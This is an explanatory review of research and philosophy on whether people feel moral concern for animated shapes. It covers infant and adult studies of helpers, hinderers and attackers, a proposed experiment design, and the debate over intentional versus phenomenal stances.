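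Scarf and colleagues (2012) offered the simpler explanation that babies may just like bouncing. In the original show, the climber bounced at the top of the hill after the helper pushed it there. In their own version, the climber bounced at the bottom instead, after the hinderer's push, and babies tended to choose the hinderer. Hamlin replied that the climber's eyes did not stay fixed on the top of the hill in these shows, so babies may not have understood what it was trying to do. Other laboratories got mixed results with the helper and hinderer.

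A much larger test came from ManyBabies, a consortium of infant laboratories that run the same experiment together. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025) reports on 1,018 babies from 37 laboratories on five continents. The analysis included 567 of them, aged between five and a half and ten and a half months. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and Hamlin was the senior author.

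| | Hamlin and colleagues (2007) | ManyBabies (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Babies | 28 in the main comparison | 567 across both conditions |
| Chose the helper over the hinderer | 26 of 28 (93%) | 49.34% |
| With an inanimate object, chose the shape that pushed it up | no reliable preference | 55.85% |

Neither ManyBabies percentage differed reliably from an even split or from the other. Chance in the small original sample cannot easily explain the gap between the original result and the ManyBabies result, because the 95% confidence interval for 26 out of 28 runs from about 77% to 98%, far above 49%. Either something about the procedure matters a great deal, or the original result was a fluke or had another cause, such as the bouncing.

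The ManyBabies infants watched a video, while the babies in the 2007 study watched solid objects move in front of them. PsyPost's *Are babies moral blank slates?* quotes Michael Frank, who founded the consortium, warning against concluding too quickly that the original finding was wrong. The ManyBabies researchers conclude that babies' preference for the helper in this task is weaker than earlier estimates suggested, is absent, or develops later.

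Their result removes much of the support that the hill experiment gave to the claim that babies judge shapes before they can speak. It has little bearing on adults, who may learn to make such judgements. Even a strong preference would have been hard to interpret, because a baby who reaches for the helper may think it good, expect it to be useful, or find it pleasant.

### Naming the aggressor and choosing it

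The same difficulty arises with adults, although adults can also say what they saw. In *Implicit social associations for geometric-shape agents more strongly influenced by visual form*, Kenward, Berggren and colleagues gave 138 students in Japan and Sweden an experiment designed for babies. In each 20-second clip, one figure chases another, knocks into it and crushes it against a frame. Ten-month-olds in an earlier study had preferred the victim in these clips. The figures were a blue ball and a yellow cube, and the aggressor was the ball for some students and the cube for others. After the clips, the experimenter put a solid copy of each figure in front of the student and said, "Which do you choose? Go on gut-feeling".

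The students understood the clips well. When asked for their impressions, 99% described the figures or their interaction in social terms, 96% gave the two figures unequal roles, such as teaser and teased, and 86% mentioned strength and weakness or hunting and being hunted. Nobody reversed the roles. Yet only 54% chose the victim, which is not reliably different from half (95% confidence interval 46% to 62%). Appearance had slightly more influence, since 59% chose the blue ball.

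Kenward and colleagues wondered whether people might have a preference they would not express, perhaps because they knew the figures weren't real. They gave 64 of the Swedish students an *implicit association test*, which measures how fast people sort items when two categories share a key. Someone who associates the aggressor with dominance should sort faster when words like "boss" and "strength" share a key with pictures of the aggressor than when they share one with pictures of the victim. Half of the students took this version, and half took one with positive and negative words.

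Neither version detected any effect of what the figures had done. The test with good and bad words found no preference for the victim, and the students didn't associate the figure they had chosen with good words either. In the dominance test, the students didn't detectably associate the aggressor with dominance more than the victim (the effect size, Cohen's *d*, was 0.09). But 75% of them associated the yellow cube with dominance more than the blue ball, whichever had been the aggressor (*d* = 0.80), so a student who had correctly described the ball crushing the cube could still be quicker to pair the cube with "boss".

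Kenward and colleagues call their study "a cautionary tale" for researchers who use shapes as if they had no associations of their own. People may find angular objects more threatening than round ones, and yellow can be a sign of danger. The experiment can't separate the effects of shape and colour, because the cube was always yellow and the ball always blue. The warning also applies to Heider and Simmel's 1944 film, in which the bully is always a large triangle and the figure that viewers called timid is always a disc. Responses to the reversed film showed that movement clearly mattered, but the figures' appearance may have made them more convincing in those roles.

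The null result for the figures' behaviour deserves less weight. Only 32 students took each version of the test, and the dominance data do not rule out an effect of behaviour of up to about *d* = 0.45. The students had also first seen the figures only minutes before, whereas most research with this method measures associations that people have held for years. Kenward and colleagues doubt that the newness of the associations explains the result, because other studies have detected newly formed ones. They suggest instead that people readily detect intentions in shapes but do not store those intentions in a way that affects their other responses, because they know that the shapes are not really agents.

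The choice between the solid figures is more informative about moral concern, but it is still an indirect measure. Nobody asked the students whether the aggressor had done wrong or whether they felt sorry for the victim, and someone can pity one figure and still prefer to pick up the other. When explaining their choice, 41% of those who chose the victim (about 30 of all 138 students) mentioned that it was weak, gentle, nice or pitiable. Not all of these reasons express sympathy, and people often invent reasons after making a choice. Students who scored higher on an empathy questionnaire were no more likely to choose the victim.

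A viewer can recognize which figure is the attacker without taking a side. A viewer who calls the triangle a bully may still not care about the disc. Some viewers may even admire the attacker. Among the students who chose the aggressor, 57% explained their choice by saying it was strong, active or dominant.

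## Does a social reading make viewers care what happens to the shapes?

No published experiment seems to have given viewers of the same film different readings and then measured their concern for the shapes. Studies that changed the reading measured brain activity or ratings of mind. Studies that came closer to measuring concern changed the movement instead, or used things other than moving shapes. When Kenward and colleagues wrote up their study of students, they knew of no published work on whether adults even approach or avoid moving shapes of this kind.

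### Babies and the attacked shape

The best-known evidence that moving shapes can arouse sympathy comes from babies. For *Rudimentary Sympathy in Preverbal Infants*, Kanakogi, Okumura and colleagues (2013) made the clips of one figure attacking another that Kenward and colleagues later showed to students. Twenty ten-month-olds watched the attack six times. Another 20 watched a version in which the researchers had moved the victim elsewhere on the screen, so that the figures never touched and seemed to move independently. Within each version, the two figures matched in speed, momentum and how much they changed shape. An experimenter who did not know which figure had been the aggressor then offered each baby solid copies of both figures.

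Of the 20 babies who had seen the attack, 16 reached for the victim. In the other group, 9 of 20 reached for the figure that had made the victim's movements. The difference is only just significant at the usual 0.05 level (*p* = 0.048). If one fewer baby had chosen the victim, *p* would have been about 0.11.

Babies might have chosen the victim just to avoid the aggressor, so a second experiment added a red cylinder that moved about by itself. Ten of 12 babies chose the victim over the cylinder, and 10 of 12 others chose the cylinder over the aggressor. The first result matters more for moral concern, because disapproval of the aggressor cannot explain why babies preferred the victim to the cylinder.

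Kanakogi and colleagues interpret the preference as a rudimentary form of sympathy. The victim had no face or voice and showed no distress, so the babies could not have caught an emotion from it, as newborns do when another baby's crying makes them cry. But a baby might instead reach for the victim because it looks harmless. The researchers acknowledge that the babies showed no clear concern and did not try to comfort the victim. They suggest that recording brain activity or measuring the pupils could help show whether the preference comes from sympathy.

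The preference also may not be robust. The babies who saw the attack later looked at still pictures of the victim and the aggressor for almost the same time (8.2 and 8.3 seconds), so the effect appeared only in reaching. Related experiments on helpers and hinderers, including the large ManyBabies study, have often found no clear preference in reaching. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, used animated figures and had detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of their 32 babies chose the helper. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* does report a preference for helpers, but in looking, which is the opposite of the pattern in Kanakogi and colleagues' data. Looking may be a less noisy measure than a single reach. None of these later experiments showed an attack, so they do not contradict the 2013 result, but they are a good reason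 not to rely heavily on groups of 12 and 20 babies.

Even a robust preference would not show that the social reading produced it. The two groups of babies saw different movements, and only one group saw one body repeatedly strike another. Kanakogi and colleagues argue that babies must have understood the figures' goals to tell who attacked whom. But a baby could favour the body that is struck without seeing either body as an agent. An experimenter can tell an adult that the figures are parts of a machine, but cannot give a ten-month-old that instruction.

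### Adults who watched the same attack

The students in Kenward and colleagues' study saw the same clips as social but showed no clear preference for the victim. Their choices don't rule out a modest preference, but it would be well below the babies' 80%.

This is the best available evidence that a social reading is not enough to make people side with a victim. Knowing that the scene is unreal may hold adults back, as Kenward and colleagues suspect, but this can't be the whole explanation, because films and plays move people who know the events are invented. A 20-second clip of a ball and a cube may also give viewers too little to get involved in.

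Adults seem to take sides with shapes in some animations. *Rooting for (and then Abandoning) the Underdog* (Kim, Allison and colleagues, 2008) reports four studies of people's tendency to support whoever is at a disadvantage, and of the limits of that tendency. In one study, viewers watched clips of round shapes rolling along a flat surface or climbing a hill, and they liked a struggling ball most. They presumably saw it as trying to get somewhere, so this looks like an effect of the intentional stance. But the climbing ball also moved differently from the others, and viewers can hope that a ball gets to the top without minding whether anything hurts it. They can also take the ball's side without a social reading, because a struggle against a slope does not need a second agent.

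SCSMI's *Caring about Characters*, a post for a society that studies how people understand films, has an example that comes closer to changing only the reading. In one of its underdog animations, a green dot stays still, and viewers can see it as parked or as stuck, perhaps with glue. The display is the same either way. Only a stuck dot is being kept from its goal, so a viewer may feel sorry for it but not for a parked one. The post invites readers to try this themselves and gives no data, but an experimenter could easily test it.

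### Pricked vegetables and groups of dots

One experiment varied both how people thought about an object and whether something painful happened to it, but it used vegetables rather than shapes. In *Minimal humanity cues induce neural empathic reactions towards non-human entities*, Vaes, Meconi and colleagues (2016) gave some vegetables a human name and described others with an adjective. They then recorded electrical activity in the brains of 18 students who saw a needle prick each vegetable or a cotton bud touch it.

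Vaes and colleagues also measured how strongly each student associated the vegetables with humans. Among students with stronger associations, the "high humanizers", the difference between the responses to the needle and the cotton bud was larger when the vegetable had a human name. The effect appeared between 130 and 180 milliseconds after the picture, and again between 360 and 540 milliseconds. The later effect was larger in students who scored higher on a measure of empathy.

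This design is useful because it varies both whether the vegetable has a human name and whether it is touched with a needle or a cotton bud. If people just responded more strongly to anything with a human name, their responses to the needle and the cotton bud would rise together. The result instead concerns how much more they responded to the needle than to the cotton bud, which is closer to caring what happens to the vegetable.

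However, the effect comes from a subgroup of a sample of 18. The researchers could not assign students to be high humanizers, and students who readily think of a named carrot as human may differ from the rest in other ways. A larger electrical response to a needle does not show that a person thinks pricking the carrot is wrong or would try to prevent it. A human name also suggests that the carrot is a person, which goes well beyond reading a shape's movements as social.

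A much larger pair of studies, from an article about moral concern, used moving dots but did not measure concern for them. Waytz, Iyer and colleagues (2019), in *Ideological differences in the expanse of the moral circle*, argue that political liberals extend compassion to wider and looser groups than conservatives do. To see whether the difference went deeper than politics, they showed 4,428 people 30 pairs of boxes, each containing six moving dots. In some boxes the dots stayed fixed in a triangle, in some they moved individually but kept the triangle's general shape, and in others they circled one another freely. People said which box in each pair they "like better".

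Conservatives were somewhat more likely to prefer the fixed patterns. The correlation was 0.20 in size, so political views explained about 4% of the variation. In a second study, with 2,074 people and groups of ten dots, the correlation was 0.15, or about 2% of the variation. Waytz and colleagues treat the dots as stand-ins for tight and loose social circles, partly because people often see human qualities in such animations. But they did not ask these viewers whether they saw the dots as social. Nothing bad happened to the dots, and someone can like a fixed pattern without caring about the dots in it.

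In both studies, Waytz and colleagues also examined participants who had answered their questions about love of family and friends, or about attachment to the nation and the world. Among these participants, preference for tight or loose dot patterns statistically accounted for a small part of the link between politics and those attachments. The researchers suggest that this preference might influence which social circles people favour, but they accept that their data cannot fully establish causation. The studies therefore provide some evidence on how politics relates to taste in patterns, but very little on whether viewers care what happens to a moving shape.

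### A design that would test it

The missing experiment would need two versions of a film, one with harm and one without, and two readings of each. In the harm version, a large triangle could push a small disc into a corner and press on it until the disc flattens and stops moving. In the no-harm version, the triangle would travel just as far but stop short, and the disc would move on. The experimenter would tell half the viewers of each version that the figures are simple creatures acting on their own, and the other half that they are parts of a machine with a hidden motor. The word "creatures" avoids describing the figures as human, though it may still suggest that they can feel something.

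Chance decides which of the four combinations each viewer gets. Afterwards, everyone answers the question "How much do you mind what happened to the disc?" on a scale from 1 to 7. The average ratings might look like this (all the numbers are invented):

| | Harm | No harm | Effect of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social reading | 5.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Mechanical reading | 2.2 | 2.0 | 0.2 |

The answer to the question is the difference between the two effects of harm:

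(5.0 − 2.5) − (2.2 − 2.0) = 2.3.

With these numbers, harm to the disc raises concern by 2.5 points under a social reading and by 0.2 points under a mechanical one, so the reading changes the effect of harm by 2.3 points.

The experiment needs a harmless version as well as a harmful one, because viewers with a social reading give higher ratings even when nothing happens to the disc (2.5 against 2.0). This difference makes up part of the 2.8-point gap between the groups in the harm condition (5.0 against 2.2). If the social group had given the unharmed disc 4.8, that gap would still be 2.8, but crushing the disc would raise the group's rating by only 0.2 points, the same as in the mechanical group. Viewers would then be warmer towards anything they took for a creature, without caring much about what happened to it.

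The no-harm version also controls for the different movements that harm requires. Pressing a disc flat may be unpleasant to watch whatever viewers think the disc is. But both groups see that change in movement, so any reaction to the movement alone should raise both groups' ratings by about the same amount and cancel out when the groups are compared. Kanakogi and colleagues varied only one of the two factors, using harm and no-harm versions, and Kenward and colleagues used only the harmful version.

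An effect of 2.3 points would be easy to detect. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 (also invented), the standard error of the difference between the two effects would be 3/√*n*, where *n* is the number of viewers in each of the four groups. About 14 viewers per group would then give an 80% chance of a significant result. An effect of half a point would need about 280 per group, or more than 1,100 people in all, so a null result from a small study would be only weak evidence against an effect of that size.

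The experimenter would also have to check that the instruction had changed what people saw. It would be safer to check this with a separate group of viewers, because asking people whether the shapes were interacting just before they rate their concern might itself prompt a social reading.

People who think they have watched a machine may find it odd to be asked to rate how much they mind what happened to a disc, and may answer "1" or "2" whatever they saw. Their ratings would then hardly vary with harm because the question makes little sense to them. It would help to give viewers a choice, such as whether to press a button that stops the triangle, as long as pressing it requires the viewer to give something up and makes sense under both readings. People may also want to protect a machine from damage, so the experimenter would have to ask them why they pressed it.

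### Finding out what caused the concern

If the result came out as in the table, a natural next step would be to ask the viewers how much they thought the disc wanted to escape and how much they thought it suffered, and see which answer better predicts their concern. Theriault and Young, who argue that the intentional stance alone does not account for moral concern, would presumably expect the answers about suffering to predict it better. But even if they clearly did, that would not show that seeing suffering caused the concern.

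The experiment randomly assigned each viewer an incentive to adopt one of the readings, so a difference between the groups can be attributed to the instruction. But the amount of suffering each viewer saw was not randomized, so it may be related to concern without causing it. Tender-hearted people, for example, may both see more pain in the disc and mind more about it. Concern can also lead viewers to see suffering, because someone who already feels sorry for the disc may conclude that it must have been in pain.

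Harm may change how people describe the figures. Harris (2020) found that people explained harmful behaviour by non-human agents in more human terms than helpful behaviour, although the pattern reversed when they predicted what the agents would do. So ratings of mind taken after the disc is crushed may partly reflect the crushing and depend on whether researchers ask for an explanation or a prediction.

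Asking about goals and feelings *before* the harm would remove some of these problems, but it would also draw attention to the disc's mind. The comparison would still be unfair if one question were a more reliable measure than the other. If people understand "Did it suffer?" more consistently than "Did it want to get out?", their answers about suffering will predict concern better for that reason alone.

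To find out which attribution matters, the experimenter could tell every viewer that the disc is trying to get out of the corner, but tell only half of them that it feels pain when something presses on it. If that half minded the crushing more, the difference would come from being told that the disc feels pain.

### Caring about a character in a story

Even if an experiment succeeded, one could still object that viewers care about the disc only as they care about a character in a story, without believing that anything on the screen has a welfare.

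Datteri (2024), in *Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness*, provides a way to state the objection more exactly. He calls people's beliefs about whether a robot really has a mind their *folk-ontological stance* towards it. His distinctions also fit moving shapes:

- A **realist** believes that the disc really is afraid.
- An **eliminativist** believes that the disc has no mental states.
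- A **fictionalist** believes that the disc is afraid within a story.

Datteri also describes agnostics, who have no belief on the matter, and reductionists, who think that something non-mental makes it true to say that the disc is afraid. He treats *instrumentalism* separately. An instrumentalist, like Dennett's chess player, decides to suppose that a thing has mental states because this helps predict its behaviour, much as people accept a premise for the sake of argument.

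Datteri doubts that attributing a mental state to a thing is a separate step from judging whether the state is real. On his account, the realist and the fictionalist attribute different things, because believing that the disc is afraid differs from believing that it is afraid in a story. This is a problem for ordinary rating scales, since both viewers could give the disc 6 out of 7 for fear and the experimenter would not know that they meant different things.

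Whether viewers believe the disc's fear is real or fictional may not matter much for prediction. Datteri quotes Thellman and Ziemke, who knew of no evidence that people's beliefs about whether a robot's mental states are real affect how well they predict its behavior. The realist and the fictionalist will both expect the disc to flee. This belief ought to matter more for moral concern, because a person who thinks the fear exists only in a story has no reason to think crushing the disc harms anyone. Datteri's paper is philosophical and contains no experiment, so whether people's concern follows their stance in this way is an open question.

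We can't tell which of the three stances viewers take from their reports of sympathy, because viewers who take any of them may feel it. An eliminativist may wince at the crushing, just as people flinch at a picture of a fall. A better test would be whether viewers will give something up for the disc when nobody will see what happens to it. This would require a live simulation, because viewers can't affect a scene that is already on film.

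After watching, each viewer could get two offers, in random order. For a small part of their payment, they can watch an ending in which the disc escapes. For the same amount, they can stop the computer from running the crushing scene a hundred more times overnight, with the screen off. The stances lead to different expectations:

| Stance | Pays for a happier ending | Pays to stop the unseen crushing |
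|---|---|---|
| Realist | probably | probably |
| Fictionalist | perhaps, for the sake of the story | no clear reason to |
| Eliminativist | perhaps, to avoid an unpleasant sight | no clear reason to |

Only the second offer separates the realist from the others. Some people would still pay to look kind, or because they guessed what the experimenter wanted. As a control, the experimenter could offer another group the chance to pay to stop an unseen run of the *harmless* scene. Viewers could also say whether they thought the disc was really afraid, afraid only in the story, or not afraid at all. Probably very few adults would claim that a disc on a screen is really afraid. If hardly anyone paid to stop the unseen crushing either, the high ratings in the first experiment would look much more like sympathy for a character than moral concern for the disc.

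## Is seeing goals in a thing a different act from seeing feelings in it?

Philip Robbins and Anthony Jack argued in 2006 that people can see goals in a thing without seeing feelings in it, because the two depend on different mental capacities. An experimenter who tells every viewer that the disc wants to escape, but tells only half of them that it feels pain, assumes that they can. Some philosophers object that anyone who sees a real intention already sees someone who has experiences. Others agree that predicting what a thing will do is different from caring about it, but think Robbins and Jack have misdescribed what makes people care.

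### The argument for a second stance

Robbins and Jack's argument goes roughly like this:

1. People can predict a thing's behaviour from its beliefs and desires without regarding it as a subject of experience.
2. People can't feel moral concern for a thing unless they regard it as a subject of experience.
3. So moral concern requires a second stance, which the intentional stance doesn't include.

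Dennett would accept the first premise, and his chess player is an example of it. Theriault and Young add Garry Kasparov's 1997 match against the IBM computer Deep Blue. Near the end of the first game, the computer made a self-defeating rook move. By one account, this shook Kasparov because the computer might have been hiding its abilities on purpose, though the real cause was a bug. A player can suspect a machine of deceit without wondering what it feels.

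Theriault and Young support the second premise with a remark of Dennett's about insanity. When we declare a man insane, we stop holding him accountable, but in most ways we still treat him as a person. His pain still counts, so concern for him must rest on something other than accountability. But we also still attribute goals to him. We expect him to look for food when he is hungry, for example. The case therefore separates concern from blame, but leaves open whether concern could exist without any attribution of goals.

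The second premise is also too strong if it covers every way of granting moral standing. Gough (2024), in *Phenomenal consciousness and moral status*, thinks that a rainforest may have interests, and so some moral status, without being conscious. In a survey of 1,493 people, Hirschhorn, Negro and Mudrik (2026) found that people closely associated consciousness with moral status, but sometimes granted moral status to things they did not consider conscious. The premise is more plausible if it covers only sympathy. People may want to protect a rainforest, but it is hard for them to feel sorry for something they believe has no feelings, unless they imagine that it does.

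Even if we grant both premises, the conclusion needs more support. Dennett's intentional stance already covers fears, so sympathy may only require a viewer who thinks a shape "wants to get out" to add that it "is in pain". Both attributions would then belong to the same stance.

Robbins and Jack avoid this by holding that the phenomenal stance involves more than attributing a state. According to Gough, they require a "felt appreciation" of what the state is like, which comes from instinctive empathy and includes involuntary bodily arousal. A person who takes the stance usually enjoys seeing another's pleasure and is distressed by seeing another's distress. Someone who can't understand what it is to feel sad can't fully regard anything else as sad, though they could still apply the word correctly.

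This makes the phenomenal stance more than a longer list, but it also makes the second premise close to true by definition. If taking the stance includes being distressed by another's distress, it is unsurprising that people who take it care. The stance combines *attributing a feeling* with *being moved by it*, and a person might do only the first.

### Autism and psychopathy

Robbins and Jack argue that the intentional and phenomenal stances are separate capacities, and that neither depends on the other, because each can fail while the other survives. On their view, the intentional stance depends on *cognitive empathy*, which is understanding what another person thinks or feels without necessarily feeling it oneself. The phenomenal stance depends on *emotional empathy*, which is sharing the feeling. They argue that autism impairs cognitive empathy and spares emotional empathy, while psychopathy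 does the reverse.

Theriault and Young review evidence from studies of autism and psychopathy. In work by James Blair, people with autism showed normal bodily arousal when they saw others in distress. Psychopaths showed reduced arousal to pictures of distress, although they did well on tests of understanding other people's minds. In a 2003 study by Richell and colleagues, psychopaths also did well on a test of identifying people's feelings from photographs of their eyes.

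Later studies support parts of this picture and complicate others:

- **Emotional empathy in autism.** Dziobek and colleagues (2008) found that people with autism scored about as well as others on some tests of emotional empathy. But Clark and colleagues (2008) found evidence of difficulty in identifying basic emotions from faces. Autism also varies so much between people that few fit a simple profile of one impaired ability and one intact one.
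- **Children with psychopathic traits.** Jones and colleagues (2010) found that these children understood other minds normally but cared less about others' feelings in imagined situations, such as having forgotten a friend's birthday and made him sad.
- **Accidental harm.** Adults with autism judged people who had caused harm by accident more harshly than others did (Moran and colleagues, 2011). Psychopaths judged them more leniently (Young and colleagues, 2012).

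Psychopaths and people with autism seem to differ from other people in opposite directions when they judge accidental harm. The researchers suggest that people with autism may give too little weight to the lack of intent, while psychopaths may not be moved by the victim's injury. These explanations fit Robbins and Jack's theory well. However, the participants were judging the person who caused the accident, and a lenient judgment of that person doesn't directly show how the participants felt about the victim.

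A larger problem is that most of this evidence separates understanding from caring, rather than goals from feelings. A psychopath who looks at a pair of eyes and correctly answers "afraid" has attributed a feeling, but seems to lack the usual response to it. Autism can make emotions as well as beliefs hard to identify. In both conditions, then, the ability to recognise feelings seems to go with the ability to recognise thoughts and goals, while the emotional response varies separately. Robbins and Jack can say that the psychopath's "afraid" is a rote attribution and doesn't count as taking the phenomenal stance. But then the evidence supports a separate capacity for being *moved* by feelings, and people may still attribute feelings in the same way as they attribute goals.

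Gray and colleagues (2011) studied attribution itself. They asked people from the general population to rate the mental capacities of various beings, and measured the raters' personality traits. People with more autistic traits attributed less agency to the beings, and people with more psychopathic traits attributed less experience. This is close to the division that Robbins and Jack need. But it is a correlation, and people who care little about others' pain may just be less willing to say that a frog or a robot can feel any. The finding also doesn't fit easily with psychopaths' good performance on the eyes test, unless recognising a feeling in a face and granting a being the capacity to feel are different abilities.

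People with damage to particular brain areas show a similar pattern to the clinical conditions. Shamay-Tsoory and colleagues (2009) linked damage to the inferior frontal gyrus with poor emotional empathy, and damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex with poor cognitive empathy. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on autism or psychopathy being uniform conditions. But it too separates two kinds of empathy, and cognitive empathy includes understanding what others feel.

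Jack and colleagues also draw on brain imaging to suggest that thinking about minds and thinking about mechanisms may inhibit each other. They compare this to a known pattern in which brain regions for attending to the outside world tend to become less active as regions for attending to oneself become more active, even when a person is resting. Friedman and Jack later associated the phenomenal stance with high activity in the default mode network and low activity in the task-positive network, which is active in many problem-solving tasks. A contrast between minds and mechanisms is relevant to the difference between social and mechanical readings of a film, but it doesn't by itself show that goals and feelings need separate stances, because seeing either one involves thinking about minds.

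### The same chase as clever and as terrified

Suppose a film shows a large triangle chasing a disc around a room with two doors. The triangle moves to block the nearer door. The disc heads for that door anyway, then turns sharply at the last moment and escapes through the other one. One group of viewers hears beforehand that the film shows a contest of wits, and another hears that the disc is terrified.

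Both groups can see the disc as wanting to get out and can predict that it will turn when the triangle commits to a move. If Robbins and Jack are right, the groups should predict the movements equally well, but only the second should feel much concern for the disc. Viewers in the first group may admire the disc's trick or hope that it escapes, as people do for a chess player in a difficult position. But if they minded its capture as much as the second group did, without having imagined on their own that it was terrified, that would count against the theory.

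Brain imaging results give some reason to think that such an instruction could work. De Greck and colleagues (2012) showed people angry and neutral faces and asked them either to empathise or to judge skin colour. Empathising produced more activity in the inferior prefrontal cortex, whether or not the face showed emotion, so people seem able to try to feel with someone on request. In other experiments that Theriault and Young describe, a coloured light told participants that an unseen partner was about to get a painful shock. Some of the brain regions that responded were also active when the participants expected a shock themselves. The light expressed pain no better than a disc does, but the participants believed that a real person would get the shock, and viewers of a film have no such belief about the disc.

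A second prediction comes from Jack and colleagues' observation that people readily describe a computer as a machine and also say that "it is trying to print". The physical and intentional stances therefore combine easily, but it is much harder to regard one thing as both a mechanism and a being that feels. Leibniz made a related point in 1714 when he imagined a visitor walking around inside a thinking machine as if it were a mill. The visitor would find only parts pushing one another, and nothing to explain a perception.

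The experimenter could therefore tell both groups that the disc contains a sensor and a motor, which steer it away from the triangle and towards any open door. On Robbins and Jack's theory, viewers could still see a clever escape, just as people still say that a printer is trying to print, but the disc should seem less terrified. If seeing goals and seeing feelings were one act, the information should weaken both about equally. The test isn't perfect, because viewers may reason that machines don't feel pain and change their answers without seeing the film any differently.

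The clinical evidence suggests that people with strong psychopathic traits should follow the chase as well as anyone, but that hearing the disc is terrified should make little difference to how much they care. People with autism report social interactions in such films less often than others do, and a viewer who doesn't see a disc running away has no reason to think it is afraid. If people with autism have intact emotional empathy, they may show little concern when they watch without explanation and much more when someone tells them the disc is terrified.

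This also shows that the two stances are less independent with shapes than with people. A crying man shows his sadness in his face, and an onlooker can share it without knowing what he wants. A disc has no face, so the main sign of its fear is that it seems to be trying to get away. Patient SM used few social or emotional words when describing the 1944 film, which fits this dependence, although amygdala damage could also have affected the two stances separately.

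Scientists who study pain in fish reason in a similar way. According to Gough, they ask whether an injured fish will give something up to get a painkiller, and treat what it wants as evidence of what it feels. Wanting can be evidence of feeling and still be different from it. But if an experimenter makes the disc look more clearly as if it wants to escape, it will probably look more frightened too.

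### The case that every intention implies an experience

Some phenomenologists, philosophers who study how things appear in experience, would reject Robbins and Jack's first premise. Quick (2022), in *Empathizing and Sympathizing With Robots*, draws on the early phenomenologists Edith Stein and Max Scheler to argue that people perceive an intentional action as coming from "an experiencing Other".

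The argument begins with the difference between an action and a movement. When the wind blows a door shut, the door moves, but nobody has shut it. When we see someone shut the door, we see a will behind the movement. Stein held that willing is something a person experiences, and that a feeling always motivates it. So anyone who sees the large triangle *shut the disc in* is already seeing a subject with experiences. The viewer sees the triangle's aim and its inner life together, rather than working out the aim first and then deciding whether to add an inner life. On Stein's account, we likewise see a person's vigour or weariness along with their walking.

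This view has some appeal in the case of the disc. A viewer who sees the far door as the disc's way *out* sees the room from the disc's side, as a place where something bad is about to happen to it. If nothing could be good or bad for the disc, it is hard to say why going through the door would count as an escape. On this view, someone could describe the disc's path exactly and predict every turn without seeing anyone trying to get away.

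The chess computer is the obvious counterexample, since people attribute aims to it and feel free to take it apart. Quick replies that when we say a machine is thinking, we are either speaking figuratively or really treating it as a subject. On this view, a player who says that the computer "wants" the bishop is speaking figuratively and does not perceive a real intention. The reply is consistent, but it gives Robbins and Jack much of what they need. They can say that the figurative attitude is the intentional stance, because Dennett never required a belief in anything behind the behaviour, and that seeing a real subject of experience is something more. The disagreement is then partly about what counts as seeing an intention.

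A case in which people attribute intentions literally but deny any experience would count against the phenomenologists. Companies looked like such a case. In *Intuitions about consciousness*, Knobe and Prinz (2008) reported that people ascribe states that involve phenomenal consciousness differently from other mental states. They asked people to rate how natural it sounded to ascribe each state to a company called Acme Corp, with higher numbers meaning more natural. In the results that Sytsma and Machery reproduce, five sentences about what the company believed, intended, wanted, knew or had decided got average ratings between 5.2 and 6.6. Five sentences about conscious experience, including one in which the company vividly imagines a purple square, got between 2.1 and 4.7.

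These results turned out to be fragile. Theriault and Young mention a study in which students in Hong Kong were more willing than American students to attribute such experiences to groups. They also report Sytsma and Machery's objection that calling a company depressed may sound odd simply because a company can't do what depressed people do, such as cry or lie awake at night. Wyrwa says in *Does the Folk Concept of Phenomenal Consciousness Exist?* (2022) that Knobe and Prinz had not matched their two sets of sentences properly, and that the difference disappeared in later studies that did.

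Some evidence also supports the phenomenologists. Waytz and colleagues (2010) showed people videos of robots and paid some of them to predict what each robot would do next, such as put the dishes in a drawer or on the counter. Those people then attributed more human qualities to the robots than people who had only watched. The qualities included consciousness and emotions as well as intentions, so trying to predict a thing may encourage people to see it as a subject. But the effect was on ratings of human likeness in general, so it could have come mainly from the items about intentions and desires.

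The students in Kenward and colleagues' study described one figure hunting another but showed no clear preference for the victim. If perceiving an intention always meant perceiving a subject that has experiences, one might expect viewers to care about any shape that seems to be trying to do something. The result doesn't refute Quick's conclusion that we *owe* some moral consideration to anything we experience as a subject, since people often fail to give what they owe. Scheler called such a failure brutality, by which he meant perceiving another's experience and disregarding it. A person who treats a human being as a log because they see only a log isn't being brutal in this sense.

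Scheler's distinction also describes psychopathy rather well, since on the evidence above psychopaths perceive what others feel but are not moved by it. If someone can see an experiencing subject and remain indifferent, then seeing one is not enough for concern, even if Stein was right that we see one behind every action. The phenomenological argument may therefore defeat Robbins and Jack's first premise, but they could still distinguish seeing a mind from caring about it.

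### Do ordinary people have a concept of phenomenal consciousness?

Wyrwa objects to the theory for a different reason. He agrees that folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining people by their mental states, does more than predict behaviour, but he argues that the phenomenal stance requires people to recognise something they may not have a concept of. In philosophy, a state is *phenomenally conscious* if there is something it is like to be in it. Examples include pain, seeing red, smelling coffee and imagining a purple square. Wyrwa argues that experiments give reason to doubt that people without philosophical training group these states together.

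Sytsma and Machery published the main experiment in 2010. Participants read about either a person or a simple robot that didn't look human. In one version, the person or robot had to pick out a red box from among boxes of other colours and put it in front of a door. In the other, the red box gave it an electric shock, and it didn't try to move the box again. Participants then rated whether it had seen red, or had felt pain, from 1 ("Clearly no") to 7 ("Clearly yes"). Philosophers denied that the robot saw red or felt pain, while other people tended to say that it saw red but didn't feel pain.

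If ordinary people had the philosophers' concept of phenomenal consciousness, they should have treated the two states alike, since both are standard examples of it. A large project to repeat studies in experimental philosophy reproduced the finding, and Sytsma and Ozdemir (2019) got the same pattern when they asked whether the robot was "experiencing red" or "experiencing pain".

However, Wyrwa himself argued in 2022 that such studies leave the question open, because two mental states are too few to show how people classify the whole range. Researchers would also have to test states such as hearing, smell, emotions and imagination, along with mental states that are not conscious, and see whether ordinary people draw the line where philosophers do. *Nastawienie świadomościowe a nastawienie intencjonalne*, a thesis from Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań, used linguistic and questionnaire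 studies and found that laypeople don't share the experts' view of consciousness. It suggests replacing the phenomenal stance with a broader "conscious stance", in which people attribute consciousness in order to predict what others will think and feel next. That would blur the distinction between the intentional stance, used for prediction, and the phenomenal stance, tied to moral concern.

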